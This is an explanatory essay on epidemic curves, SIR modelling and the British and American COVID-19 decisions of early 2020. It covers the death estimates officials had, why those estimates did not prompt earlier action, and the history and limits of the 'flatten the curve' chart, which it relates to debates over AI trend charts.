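# Epidemic curves and modelling reports in the COVID-19 decisions of March 2020, and what they suggest about AI trend charts

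## How epidemic curves work and who advised the two governments

In mid-March 2020 the British and American governments changed their response to COVID-19 within days of each other. Until then both had relied mainly on mild advice, such as washing hands and staying at home when ill. On 16 March Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, warned that without drastic action cases could double every five or six days, and from 23 March his government prohibited non-essential contact and travel (Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, 2021, *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK*). President Donald Trump also announced national distancing guidelines on 16 March, and over the next two weeks or so governors ordered most Americans to stay at home. The same day, a team at Imperial College London published Report 9, a modelling paper with very large death estimates. What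 moved the two governments is an open question. Many accounts say they acted because of the numbers in Report 9, after warnings in words had failed, but officials had had large death estimates for weeks before policy changed.

People now compare AI with the early months of COVID-19. In *Something big is happening in AI*, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer (2026) told readers to think back to February 2020 and suggested that AI had reached the stage at which warnings still seem overblown. Michael Lind (2026) used the comparison to dismiss alarm in his headline, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, and argued that existing law, with modifications, can deal with AI. Rutger Bregman (2026) argued from the charts themselves in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, writing that the forecasters who got AI right looked at a graph of progress and assumed that the line would keep rising exponentially.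 March 2020 is the obvious place to check whether a chart of a fast trend can make a government act early.

### Growth, R and doubling time

An epidemic curve is a graph of new infections, cases, hospital patients or deaths over time. Its early part steepens because infected people infect others, who infect others in turn. The reproduction number, or R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. R0 is its value when nobody is immune and nothing is done to slow the spread. With an R of 2, one infection leads to two, then four, then eight. This is exponential growth, in which the number multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. When R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the epidemic shrinks.

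R doesn't measure how fast a virus spreads. If each patient infects two others, the virus spreads far faster when this happens within five days than when it takes a month. The doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to double, measures speed directly. Gog and Hollingsworth (2021) recall in *Epidemic interventions* that British modellers disagreed in early 2020 about whether the doubling time was nearer three days or five.

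A doubling time of three days rather than five makes a large difference within weeks. If 1,000 people catch the virus today and daily new infections double every three days, they will double seven times in three weeks and reach 1,000 × 2⁷, or 128,000 a day. If they double every five days, they will double only 4.2 times and reach 1,000 × 2⁴·², or about 18,400 a day, roughly a seventh as many. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues point out that with a three-day doubling time, a country that doubled its hospital beds overnight would gain three days.

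The number of people already infected matters as well as the growth rate. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues note that estimates of R in Britain stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 for weeks in August and September 2020, while cases rose only slowly. In December R was generally a little lower, but hospitals were close to being overwhelmed because many more people were already infected.

### Why an epidemic peaks

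The simplest standard account of the whole curve is the SIR model, which sorts a population of N people into those still susceptible (S), those infected and infectious (I), and those recovered (R). Thompson (2020), in *Epidemiological models are important tools for guiding COVID-19 interventions*, gives it in three equations:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − μI

dR/dt = μI

People leave the susceptible group at a rate that depends on the numbers of susceptible and infected people and on β, which measures how readily infection passes between them. They join the infected group, then leave it at a rate μ as they stop being infectious. From there they enter the recovered group, which Thompson labels "removed" because it includes the dead. The R in the third equation is the number of people in this group, not the reproduction number. The reproduction number is R0 = βN/μ, because one infected person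 in a wholly susceptible population infects βN people a day for an average of 1/μ days.

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at a rate of μ(R0 − 1) a day. With an infectious period of five days and an R0 of 2, they double about every three and a half days. As people recover, more of an infected person's contacts are already immune. The number of infected people peaks when the susceptible group has shrunk to N/R0, because each infected person then infects one other on average. For an R0 of 3 this happens once two-thirds of the population have had the virus, a share known as the herd immunity threshold.

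Infections continue past the threshold because many people are infectious at the peak and go on infecting others as the epidemic declines. Gog and Hollingsworth derive two results that depend only on R0. The largest share of the population infected at any one time is 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0, and the share z that the virus eventually infects solves z = 1 − e^(−R0·z). With an R0 of 3, 30% of the population is infected at the peak and 94% in total. With an R0 of 2, the shares are 15% and 80%. A lasting cut of one-third in transmission, from an R0 of 3 to 2, therefore halves the peak and delays it, but four in five people still catch the virus.

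The model makes simplifying assumptions that matter for precise numbers: everybody mixes with everybody else, people become infectious as soon as they catch the virus, and immunity lasts. Gog and Hollingsworth recommend it as a benchmark for more elaborate models but would not use it for detailed policy. An epidemic can also peak early because people meet less, which lowers β. The first British wave ended this way in the spring of 2020. Either way, the running total of infections traces an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Epidemiologists have an advantage over AI forecasters because they know roughly how many people there are to infect. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post on AI forecasting, points out that much of what would set a ceiling on AI progress is still unclear.

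### What the delays hide

Officials can't observe infections as they happen. They see positive tests, then hospital patients, then deaths, each reflecting infections from an earlier date. To estimate deaths from infections, modellers use the infection fatality ratio, the share of all infected people who die, including people whose infections were never detected. It is lower than the death rate among confirmed cases because testing misses many mild infections. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) estimated the ratio at 0.9% for Great Britain, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 1.4%. It rose steeply with age, from 0.002% in children under ten to 9.3% in people over eighty.

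They also assumed about five days from infection to symptoms and another five from symptoms to hospital. Ward and Johnsen (2021), in *Understanding an evolving pandemic*, later used much fuller British records and found averages of 8.0 to 9.7 days from infection to hospital, depending on the period, and 17.4 to 24.7 days from infection to death. The early evidence was thin. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* lists three studies, of 24, 34 and 41 patients, that put the average time from symptoms to death at 18 to 20 days.

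The table adds these delays to the worked example. It assumes that 4.4% of infected people, the share used in Report 9, go to hospital after ten days and that 0.9% die after 21 days.

| | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| New infections on day 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New infections on day 21 | 128,000 | 18,400 |
| Hospital admissions on day 21 | 560 | 200 |
| Deaths on day 21 | 9 | 9 |
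| Deaths on day 42 from infections on day 21 | 1,150 | 165 |

On day 21, a minister who looked only at deaths would see nine in each epidemic, although one is seven times the size of the other. In reality, delays vary from patient to patient, so the faster epidemic would already show somewhat more deaths. Even if all transmission stopped that day, daily deaths would keep rising for another three weeks. The delay also makes it hard to see when a measure is working. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that a measure would have no visible effect on hospital numbers until two to three weeks after it began.

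### Mitigation, suppression and the meaning of a projection

Without a vaccine or an effective drug, governments had only non-pharmaceutical interventions, such as isolation, distancing and school closure. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish two strategies for using them. Mitigation slows the epidemic and lowers its peak but leaves R above 1 until enough people are immune for infections to fall. Suppression pushes R below 1, so that infections fall straight away, and then has to keep R there.

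Suppression requires cutting transmission by more than 1 − 1/R0, which is more than half if R0 is 2 and more than two-thirds if it is 3. Suppression also leaves most people susceptible, so infections climb again if the measures end too soon. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues calculate how many days of lockdown it takes to offset a day without distancing. If R is 2 with no distancing and 0.8 under lockdown, it takes (2 − 1)/(1 − 0.8), or five, days to bring infections back to where they were.

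Modellers compare such strategies with scenario projections, which people easily mistake for forecasts. A forecast is a statement about what will happen, with all the uncertainty folded in. A scenario projection is a calculation of what would happen under stated assumptions, and it usually comes with no estimate of how likely those assumptions are, as Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, explain. The reasonable worst case that British officials use for planning belongs with the scenarios: it is severe but plausible, and nobody offers it as the expected outcome. (Usage varies. In the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College keeps "projection" for the case in which present conditions simply continue.)

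A recent example shows how much a projection can depend on the assumption about growth. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* covers the 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a relative of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. From one set of reports, which stood at 2,073 cases in July, the paper projects about 2,435 cases by mid-January 2027 under one assumption about how growth slows, 3,508 under another, and 10,839 if the recent rate of increase continues unchanged.

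*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, a review of a large American modelling project, separates two tests of a projection: whether its scenario resembled what happened, and whether its numbers were sound given that scenario. A projection of deaths if nobody acts fails the first test as soon as people act, so a death toll lower than projected doesn't by itself show whether the modelling was good.

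### How advice reached the two governments

In Britain, the modelling went through the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling, Operational sub-group (SPI-M-O), which first met about the new virus on 27 January 2020. According to Brooks-Pollock and colleagues, who contributed to SPI-M-O, civil servants turned each policy question into one that a model could answer, at least two teams worked on it independently, and the group then agreed a consensus statement. SPI-M-O reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which had first met about the virus on 22 January. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired SAGE, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, co-chaired it.

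SAGE in turn reported to COBR, the committee in which ministers and officials handle emergencies, and Vallance and Whitty advised the prime minister. Heather Hallett (2025), who chairs the public inquiry, stresses in its report *Core decision-making and political governance* that SAGE gave only scientific advice and did not make policy. SPI-M-O's remit was narrower and excluded economics and behaviour. Behavioural scientists had their own SAGE sub-group, but Graham Medley, SPI-M-O's co-chair, told the inquiry that links between the two groups were at first "non-existent".

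The route for scientific advice also changed in mid-March, just as the decisions were being made, when the government set up new ministerial groups. Vallance said that for the next two months advice went directly into regular meetings at 10 Downing Street, but its path into the new groups was less clear. The inquiry judged COBR suitable for the first response to an emergency but inadequate for a long pandemic, according to its summary, which the local blog East Devon Watch reposted as *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

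The American arrangement was looser. Trump set up the White House Coronavirus Task Force at the end of January 2020, and Vice President Mike Pence took charge of it a month later. Deborah Birx coordinated it, and Anthony Fauci, the head of the federal infectious disease institute, was its best-known scientific member. The Task Force could advise the president, who could restrict entry to the country and issue national guidelines. But the states held most of the legal power to close schools and businesses or order people to stay at home. Governors used it on different dates and to different degrees, and some left much of the decision to cities and counties.

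## Warnings in January, February and early March 2020

### British warnings in words

The British government rated the threat from the new virus in a word or two. On 13 January the New and Emerging Respiratory Virus Threats Advisory Group (NERVTAG), a committee of scientists, agreed that the risk to the British population was "very low". The group endorsed a rise to "low" on 21 January. On 30 January the government raised the rating to "moderate", where it stayed until 12 March. According to *UK PM Johnson listened to his scientists about coronavirus* (2020), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Dawn, the Department of Health would not explain how it defined the levels or what action, if any, a change of level triggered. The Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, circulated an explanation that the risk was moderate for the population but low for any one person, which readers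 could take as either a moderate or a low warning.

On 21 February, as an outbreak came to light in northern Italy, NERVTAG met by phone and kept the risk level at moderate. John Edmunds, an epidemic modeller at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, was on the call, but nobody could hear him because of technical trouble. He emailed afterwards to ask for the level to be raised to "high". The minutes contain no detailed reason for keeping it at moderate. Edmunds told Reuters he had wondered whether people still thought the disease was mild.

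Neil Ferguson, who led the modelling team at Imperial College, wrote to Whitty and Vallance the same day. He recalls telling them that Britain urgently needed a strategy for the first signs of local spread (*Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, 2023). Whitty did not accept that local spread was inevitable and thought it was too early to talk about ending containment, the policy of finding and isolating individual cases.

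The modellers' joint statements were hardly more precise. On 10 February SPI-M-O (2020) said there was a "realistic probability" that isolation and contact tracing could not contain outbreaks outside China. A minister could have read that phrase as anything from a fair chance to a likely event. Three days later Whitty told the BBC that a British outbreak was still a matter of "if" rather than "when". The public wording became firmer only at the start of March, when a director of Public Health England called widespread transmission in the country "highly likely", as the BBC's *Coronavirus* reported.

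### British warnings in numbers

Senior advisers had estimates of the epidemic's potential scale within days of SAGE's first meeting. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who sat on SPI-M-O, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) about a calculation he emailed to colleagues on 25 January. Using World Health Organization (WHO) figures of 2 for R0 and 4% for the death rate, he estimated that almost half of all Britons would catch the virus within about a year, that the country's death rate would at least double and that the health system would be completely overwhelmed. Half of the population of 67 million is about 33 million, and 4% of that is 1.3 million deaths, compared with about 600,000 deaths from all causes in a normal year.

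Woolhouse added that this was not a worst case and that undergraduates could do the sum in a few minutes on a pocket calculator. Ferguson replied within about an hour that he fully agreed. He and Jeremy Farrar, the director of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, had said the same to Vallance and Whitty the night before. Woolhouse then wrote to Catherine Calderwood, Scotland's chief medical officer, that the death rate could triple.

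The 4% was too high, because Chinese hospitals were missing most mild infections. To correct for this, Ferguson's team at Imperial used test results from 12 flights that took foreigners home from Wuhan between 29 January and 8 February. Health workers had tested everyone on board, whether or not they had symptoms. The results suggested that about 1% of people in Wuhan were infected at the peak, and that official counts included only about one infection in 19. The team estimated the death rate among reported cases at 18%, used that factor to scale it down, and on 10 February published an infection fatality ratio for China of 0.8% to 0.9%.

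Some members of SAGE and SPI-M-O doubted that the estimate was reliable or would hold in Britain, and they did not want to depend on one group. In its *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (Covid-19)*, dated 17 February, SPI-M-O (2020) called the ratio difficult to derive and gave no figure. But it wrote that about 80% of the population would catch the virus if it spread as it had in Wuhan. For planning, SPI-M-O instead used the reasonable worst case for pandemic influenza.

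That influenza scenario was already very severe. The Cabinet Office's *Ministerial Table Top Exercise Novel Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020) lists the ministers who took part in a rehearsal for a coronavirus epidemic on 12 February, chaired by Matt Hancock, the health secretary. They may have used a Public Health England exercise scenario that the inquiry released in 2023. It was set on 14 April 2020 and forecast about 840,000 excess deaths over a 16-week wave. Government policy in the scenario was still to keep schools open.

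On 27 February, SAGE adopted a worst case specific to COVID-19, in which 80% of the population might become infected and 1% of those infected might die (*SAGE 11 minutes*, 2020). The next day, in a note titled *Covid-19*, Katharine Hammond (2020) wrote that up to 520,000 people could die as a direct result of the virus in this worst case. Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the government's emergency planning unit, added that the numbers were for planning and were "not a prediction".

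On 2 March SPI-M-O issued a new consensus statement. It repeated the 80% figure and gave the first best estimate of the infection fatality ratio, 0.5% to 1%. The text did not include the result of multiplying the two figures. SAGE's secretariat was then taking 80% of the population to be about 52.5 million people, which gives between 262,000 and 525,000 deaths.

Whitty outlined this to the public the next day, at a press conference with Johnson. He mentioned the 80% and the deaths that would follow, but said that the number infected would probably be "a lot lower" and that any total was "largely speculative". Johnson described the country as extremely well prepared and joked that he was still shaking hands with everyone. SAGE also met that day. *SAGE 12 minutes* (2020) records its advice that the share infected and the share dying were both likely to be below the worst case, depending on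 how well measures worked. Two days later SAGE concluded that there were "no scientific grounds to move away from containment", but *SAGE 13 minutes* (2020) also records advice to begin isolating people with symptoms and their households within one to two weeks.

The government told travellers returning from Hubei, the Chinese province around Wuhan, to isolate themselves from 11 February, and extended this to people arriving from Iran, northern Italy and part of South Korea two weeks later. On 3 March it published an action plan with four headings: contain, delay, research and mitigate. Officials also used the death estimates to prepare for deaths, and Hammond's note lists the dignified treatment of the dead among the aims of British strategy. But until mid-March nobody in government used the same estimates to argue for stopping the epidemic.

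### American warnings

On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, who ran the respiratory disease centre at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gave reporters a blunter warning than any British official had given in public. She said that the virus would spread within the United States, that only the timing was uncertain, and that it might severely disrupt everyday life. She talked about closing schools and working from home, and said she had told her own family to prepare, but she gave no estimate of infections or deaths.

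American share prices fell by about 3% that day, after a similar fall the day before. Trump, who was flying home from India, complained to his health secretary, Alex Azar, that Messonnier had frightened the markets. The next evening he told the country that the risk was still very low and that the 15 cases detected inside the United States would soon be close to zero. The New York Times reported in April 2020 that senior health officials had rehearsed an outbreak on 21 February, concluded that the country would soon need distancing measures, and planned to tell Trump so when he returned, but the meeting never took place.

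Words did have an effect. Messonnier alarmed a great many people in one morning without a chart or a figure, and the White House then treated the alarm itself as the problem to solve.

Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, argued for an immediate ban on travel from China in a memo to the National Security Council on 29 January, which gave a worst case of 543,000 American deaths. In a second memo, addressed to the president on 23 February, he warned that a pandemic could infect as many as 100 million Americans and kill one to two million. He asked for at least $3 billion for protective equipment, treatments and vaccines.

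The administration then took steps close to both requests. Trump barred most foreign travellers coming from China on 31 January, and the White House asked Congress for $2.5 billion on 24 February. Health officials had also pressed for these steps, so it is hard to tell how much the memos contributed. Both memos concentrated on borders and supplies, and daily life in the country continued as normal. When reporters published the memos in April, Trump said that he had not seen them. Navarro was a well-known critic of China, which may have made a memo about shutting out Chinese travellers easier to discount.

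Doctors and emergency planners inside and outside the government shared their fears in an email chain they called Red Dawn, after a 1984 film about an invasion of the United States. Carter Mecher, a physician at the Department of Veterans Affairs, wrote on 28 January that the projected size of the outbreak already seemed hard to believe, and called for closing colleges and universities. James Lawler of the University of Nebraska, who was also on the chain, told hospital managers on 26 February that his best guess for the United States was 96 million infections, 4.8 million hospital admissions and 480,000 deaths. Some people on the chain held senior posts, but none had the authority to close schools.

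Even without any of this, Trump knew that the virus was dangerous. In a recorded call on 7 February, he told the journalist Bob Woodward that it was deadlier than even a severe flu. In March he told Woodward that he had wanted to play it down to avoid a panic.

### Why the numbers did not change policy

The table lists the main death estimates that advisers and officials passed on before mid-March. "Implied" marks a total that the people giving the warning did not state.

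| Date in 2020 | Who gave it | Deaths | How they described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Woolhouse, to other scientists | About 1.3 million in Britain (implied) | Based on central estimates |
| 29 January | Navarro, to the National Security Council | 543,000 in the US | Worst case |
| 23 February | Navarro, to Trump | 1 to 2 million in the US | What a full pandemic could do |
| 28 February | Hammond, using SAGE's assumptions | Up to 520,000 in Britain | Reasonable worst case |
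| 2 March | SPI-M-O, to SAGE | 262,000 to 525,000 in Britain (implied) | Best estimates, if the virus spread as in Wuhan |

Vague risk labels cannot explain much of the delay inside government, because senior officials and advisers did not have to rely on them. Whitty and Vallance had heard the modellers' fears by 24 January, and senior officials had a figure of half a million deaths by the end of February. The labels may well have kept the public calm, and Edmunds was right that "moderate" was a poor description of what he and his colleagues expected.

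The way people read the worst case did more damage. Ferguson believed that a fatality ratio of about 1% was likely, and said so at several SAGE meetings. He suspects that calling it a "reasonable worst case" led people in government to assume that the truth would be milder. The documents that presented the figure encouraged this assumption. SAGE introduced the 1% as a reduction from earlier planning assumptions, which had applied the death rate among known cases to everyone infected. A table by SAGE's secretariat, *Current understanding of COVID-19 compared with NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions* (2020), set 520,000 deaths from COVID-19 beside 820,000 from the influenza worst case, so anyone who had planned for the influenza figure could take the COVID-19 figure as good news.

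Even at an infection fatality ratio of 0.5%, the bottom of SPI-M-O's range, the projected death toll was 262,000, which should have been frightening. Later studies that Ferguson cites put the ratio in the first British wave at roughly 1% or somewhat higher. SAGE expected a milder outcome than the worst case, but that expectation depended on interventions the government had yet to introduce, so ministers who took comfort from it were relying on decisions they had not made.

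Officials had also not compared the expected epidemic with hospital capacity. Hammond noted that nobody had yet modelled deaths from an overloaded health service, and SAGE's 1% fatality estimate left them out. Yet the figures needed for the comparison were available by 2 March. SPI-M-O estimated that 8% of infected people would need hospital care, which comes to 4.2 million admissions. The government's planning curve put half of all cases in the three peak weeks, which implies about 700,000 admissions a week. England, with more than four-fifths of Britain's population, had roughly 100,000 general hospital beds. Imperial later cut the 8% to 4.4%, which would still have meant about 385,000 admissions a week.

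SAGE had the comparison between bed demand and supply in words on 3 March, ten days before it came to dominate the argument. Ferguson quotes a summary paper from that day's meeting, which warned that whatever the measures under study achieved, demand for beds in the worst case would "greatly exceed supply". He says health service representatives first stated on the record on 13 March that every mitigation policy under study would overwhelm hospitals many times over. The lack of a comparison therefore helps explain the response in February, but not in the first days of March.

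A high estimate of deaths is also of limited use to a minister who has no way to act on it. SPI-M-O advised on 2 March that measures to reduce contact would flatten the peak but were unlikely to cut total infections greatly, and that cases would surge again after any measures strong enough to bring R down to about 1. An official could conclude from this that most of the deaths would happen whatever the government did.

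Ferguson describes an Imperial paper for SAGE's meeting of 25 February that included combinations of measures strong enough to push R below 1, so Edmunds was not quite right when he told Reuters that neither his group nor Imperial modelled a Chinese-style lockdown. He said that it did not seem to be on the agenda. The paper showed only cases over time, not hospital demand or deaths, and treated the second wave after the measures ended as a reason against them. Whitty's immediate worry was that such measures would push the epidemic into the autumn or winter, when hospitals are busiest. Over the next two weeks SAGE mostly asked for modelling of milder policies that would avoid a second peak. Imperial's work for the meeting of 5 March still included packages of measures that would suppress the first wave, but Ferguson says that until 13 March SAGE discussed the timing of measures only as part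 of mitigation. Neither Ferguson nor SAGE pressed for suppression, although Imperial had modelled something close to the eventual policy.

This way of thinking came largely from planning for influenza. Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy had a "working presumption" that the government would not impose restrictions on daily life, but would encourage people with symptoms to stay at home. Ferguson, who had worked on pandemic plans for about 15 years, could not recall any discussion with British or American officials of holding R below 1 nationwide for a long period. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 November 2023* (2023), Hancock objected to the phrase "absence of a plan" and said that there had been plans, but they were not adequate.

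Scientists who advised the government told Reuters that the influenza plan had not clouded their thinking, and pointed out that its worst case was as bad as anything they expected from COVID-19. That is true of the death toll, but the part of the plan that mattered was its presumption against restrictions. The American response is a reason not to blame the plan for everything, though. The American government moved no sooner than the British one, even though its influenza guidance had recommended long school closures and distancing in a severe pandemic since 2007. Mecher had helped to develop that guidance, and Messonnier was describing measures from it on 25 February.

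Many British advisers also assumed that the public would refuse a lockdown. When China closed Wuhan on 23 January, they concluded that no democracy could do the same. This view became hard to maintain when northern Italy imposed its own restrictions in late February. Ferguson says Italy convinced him that such measures were feasible in Britain, although he thought at the time that they would be unsustainable and very costly. Even so, SAGE said on 5 March that stopping all social contact in public places, including restaurants and bars, would work but would be "very difficult to implement". That judgement was about politics and policing, and SAGE's epidemiologists were no better placed to make it than ministers were.

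Finally, the people who were most worried held back. Edmunds told Reuters that he had been wary of causing unnecessary panic. Ferguson says that until the week of 9 March he voiced his concerns only "in measured terms". He did so because SAGE's members had often heard that their job was to give scientific advice and not policy advice, he could not see what planning was under way elsewhere, and he believed that scientists should not campaign for a policy. Hammond also wrote of the need to balance precaution against overreacting, though she thought the risk of overreacting was shrinking as the virus spread. In the United States, what happened after Messonnier's briefing gave other officials a practical reason to hold back.

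None of these explanations is enough by itself, and some reinforced others. If officials believe that an epidemic will run its course whatever they do, they will use a death estimate to plan mortuary places, not to decide whether to close the pubs. The evidence fits this explanation better than the idea that the government lacked numbers. Poor surveillance added to the delay. Until March, British testing concentrated on people who had travelled to places with known outbreaks, so it could hardly find local spread. Ferguson told SPI-M-O colleagues on 27 February that he was more than 95% certain the virus was already spreading in Britain, but he was inferring this and had no case count to support it.

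### The inquiry's finding and the advisers' replies

When Hallett presented the inquiry's report in November 2025, she called February 2020 "a lost month". She said all four UK governments knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would be infected, with very heavy loss of life, but failed to grasp the urgency. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* also blames misleading assurances from the Department of Health and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared. It praises the quality of SAGE's advice but says the government never gave SAGE clear objectives. That fits the record of early March, when nobody had asked SAGE how to prevent an epidemic, so it compared ways of reshaping one.

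The inquiry was more critical of Whitty's advice on containment. According to the BBC, it found that he had not wanted Britain to be the first country to abandon containment, and preferred to wait until the WHO accepted that there was a pandemic. The inquiry called this the wrong approach, given how far the virus had already spread. Whitty had told the inquiry in 2023 that, with hindsight, the country had acted a bit too late in the first wave.

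Other advisers have defended themselves. Vallance's spokesman told Reuters in 2020 that SAGE gives advice and ministers make decisions. Woolhouse, despite his January emails, said at the time that the government had consistently responded to changing facts. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser in 2020, dismissed the inquiry's report as a mix of "coverups and rewriting history". Ferguson accepts that SAGE was slow. He calls it regrettable that SAGE took more than two weeks to adopt a fatality ratio near his team's first estimate, and "even more regrettable" that the government took longer still to accept that the worst case was likely.

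## The "flatten the curve" chart and the policy it supported

While officials kept most of their death estimates private, a chart with no numbers on it spread around the world. It has two humps. The tall, narrow one is the epidemic if nobody does anything, and the low, wide one is the epidemic if people take precautions. In the best-known versions, a horizontal line marks how many patients hospitals can treat, and the low hump stays under it. On 12 March, the British government used a chart of this kind to explain its policy.

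### From a planning document to an animation

The chart first appeared in the CDC's *Interim Pre-pandemic Planning Guidance* (2007), a guide to slowing an influenza pandemic in the months before a vaccine is ready. Pixel Envy's *The Story Behind the Coronavirus ‘Flatten the Curve’ Chart* quotes the journalist Mark Wilson, who could find nobody at the CDC who remembered its creator.

The original chart listed three numbered goals: to delay the rise in cases to allow time for a vaccine, to lower the peak, and to reduce the total number of cases. It had no line showing healthcare capacity, although the guidance warned that demand at the peak of a severe pandemic would "vastly exceed" the supply of beds, ventilators and staff. The hope of reducing total cases came partly from 1918, when American cities that introduced several measures early tended to have lower peaks and lower overall death rates.

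In late February 2020 Rosamund Pearce, a data journalist at The Economist, redrew the chart for an article on the new virus. She said she kept close to the CDC's shapes because people are used to charts being precise, so they easily mistake a sketch of an idea for a prediction (quoted in Boumans, 2021, *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19*). She left out the numbered goals, and with them the point that precautions could reduce the total number of infections (Hamilton, 2021, *‘Flatten the curve’ was everywhere, but it didn’t change people’s pandemic attitudes*).

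Drew Harris, a population health specialist, then added a dotted line showing the health care system's capacity and posted his version on Twitter. The line made the danger to hospitals visible for the first time. IDSC's *Why the Flatten-the-Curve Chart Worked* quotes his comment that control measures "may only delay cases, not prevent" them. This contradicted the CDC's third goal, but Harris wrote that the delay was still worthwhile because it could determine whether a patient got an intensive care bed or a place in a tent in the car park.

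On 9 March the microbiologist Siouxsie Wiles and the illustrator Toby Morris published an animated version on The Spinoff, a New Zealand website. It alternates between two futures. In one, a man dismisses the virus as a cold or flu, and the curve rises above the capacity line. In the other, a woman advises people to be careful but not to panic, and the curve stays below the line. *The story behind 'flattening the curve,' the defining chart of the coronavirus* (Wilson, 2020) called this the clearest form of the idea. Millions of people shared the animation, according to Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum. Jacinda Ardern, the prime minister, held up a printed copy at a press conference, and Barack Obama shared a link to an article that featured it.

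Baryon's *Data visualization in a time of pandemic* points out that the two humps in the animation look about equal in area. The area under a graph of new infections is the total number of people infected, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that everyone who was going to catch the virus would still catch it, only later.

### Why the picture persuaded people

Early in March, many people thought that most of the population would eventually catch the virus. If so, it was hard to see why a healthy person should stay at home. The chart gave a reason by showing that it matters when people fall ill, because hospitals can treat only so many at once. *Flattening the curve to curb an epidemic* (Nerlich, 2020) quotes a Twitter user who explained that closing schools and cancelling events was meant to keep people from catching the virus "too fast".

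Viewers could understand the chart without doing any arithmetic. It showed two possible futures and a single threshold, hospital capacity, and viewers could act that same day to help bring about the better future. Nan Li, who studies science communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks the emphasis on hospitals worked because people could imagine their own local hospital filling up.

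The chart's lack of data may also have helped it succeed. In a Mother Jones article quoted by FlowingData, Abigail Weinberg describes the chart as too artless to be art and not empirical enough to be science, and attributes its success to falling between the two. It had axes and looked like an expert's work, but it contained no numbers that people could dispute as wrong for their country.

Nerlich noticed a drawback of the chart as early as 10 March. People shared it to encourage each other to wash their hands and keep their distance, which reminded her of climate campaigns that asked households to put less water in the kettle while governments did little. She found it "utterly baffling" that the British government was in no hurry to begin the "delay" phase of its own action plan.

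### How low the capacity line should have been

On 13 March Joscha Bach, an AI researcher and cognitive scientist, attacked the chart in a widely read post, *Don't "Flatten the Curve," squash it!* (2020). He wrote that none of the popular versions had numbers on the axes, and that most put the capacity line at a third to two-thirds of the height of the tall hump. He argued that viewers would think modest precautions could keep cases within capacity.

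Bach assumed that 55% of the US population, or 180 million people, would catch the virus by the end of the year, and that 6% of them, or 10.8 million, would each need a ventilator for about four weeks. If the cases followed a bell curve, about 3 million people would need one at the peak. Hospitals and the national stockpile had about 170,000 ventilators. The capacity line therefore belonged at about 6% of the height of the peak (170,000 ÷ 3,000,000), where it would be hard to tell from the horizontal axis.

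Four days later, Bach added that 2% to 3% was a better estimate of the share needing intensive care. That lowers the peak to between 1 and 1.5 million patients and raises the capacity line to between 11% and 17% of the peak's height. Report 9, published between the two versions of his post, put peak demand at over 30 times the supply of intensive care beds, which places the line at about 3% of the peak. In all of these estimates, the line is far lower than in the popular drawings.

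Bach then argued that flattening could not work. He calculated that the country would have to stretch the epidemic over more than a decade to keep 10.8 million patients within 170,000 ventilators. Some of that length comes from the curve's bell shape, which leaves most of the ventilators idle in the early and late years. If every ventilator were always in use, treating all the patients would take 10.8 million × 4 weeks ÷ 170,000, or 254 weeks, nearly five years. With Bach's revised shares, it would take between 1.6 and 2.4 years.

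The best reply, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong titled *Mind viruses about body viruses*, addressed this part of the argument. It objected that Bach had kept the number of infections the same in both curves, a mistake he shared with the charts he was criticising. Measures that slow an epidemic also reduce the number of people who ever catch the virus, which is the CDC's third goal.

The SIR model shows roughly how much this matters. The table assumes an R0 of 2, a cut in transmission that lasts for the whole epidemic, and demand for beds that rises and falls with the number of people infected. With no measures, 80% of the population would eventually catch the virus.

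| Height of the capacity line, as a share of the peak with no measures | R that keeps the peak under the line | Cut in transmission | Share eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in many popular versions | 1.58 | 21% | 63% |
| 17%, Bach's highest revised figure | 1.28 | 36% | 40% |
| 6%, Bach's first figure | 1.15 | 42% | 25% |

Flattening the curve to a realistic line is therefore possible in principle and would prevent half or more of the infections, so Bach's figure of a decade is wrong. But his main point still holds. If the line is at half the height of the original peak, people need to cut transmission by only a fifth, which careful hygiene and staying at home when ill might conceivably achieve. If the line is at 6% of that height, they need to cut transmission by 42%, and cutting it by just over 50% would make the epidemic shrink from the start. A country that could flatten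 the curve enough to protect its hospitals was therefore most of the way to suppression. It would also have to keep its measures in place for a very long time, because a 42% cut leaves R at about 1.15, and with an infectious period of five days, infections then take about 23 days to double.

Another reply was that Bach had taken a slogan too literally. Many epidemiologists who urged people to flatten the curve also wanted severe measures, and the animation contrasted taking care with doing nothing, not with a lockdown. One commenter on the LessWrong post compared the phrase to a motivational poster and thought the trouble began when people read it as a policy. This is a fair defence of Wiles and Morris, who were trying to reach people who thought the virus was no worse than flu, but a weaker one of governments, which had to choose a policy.

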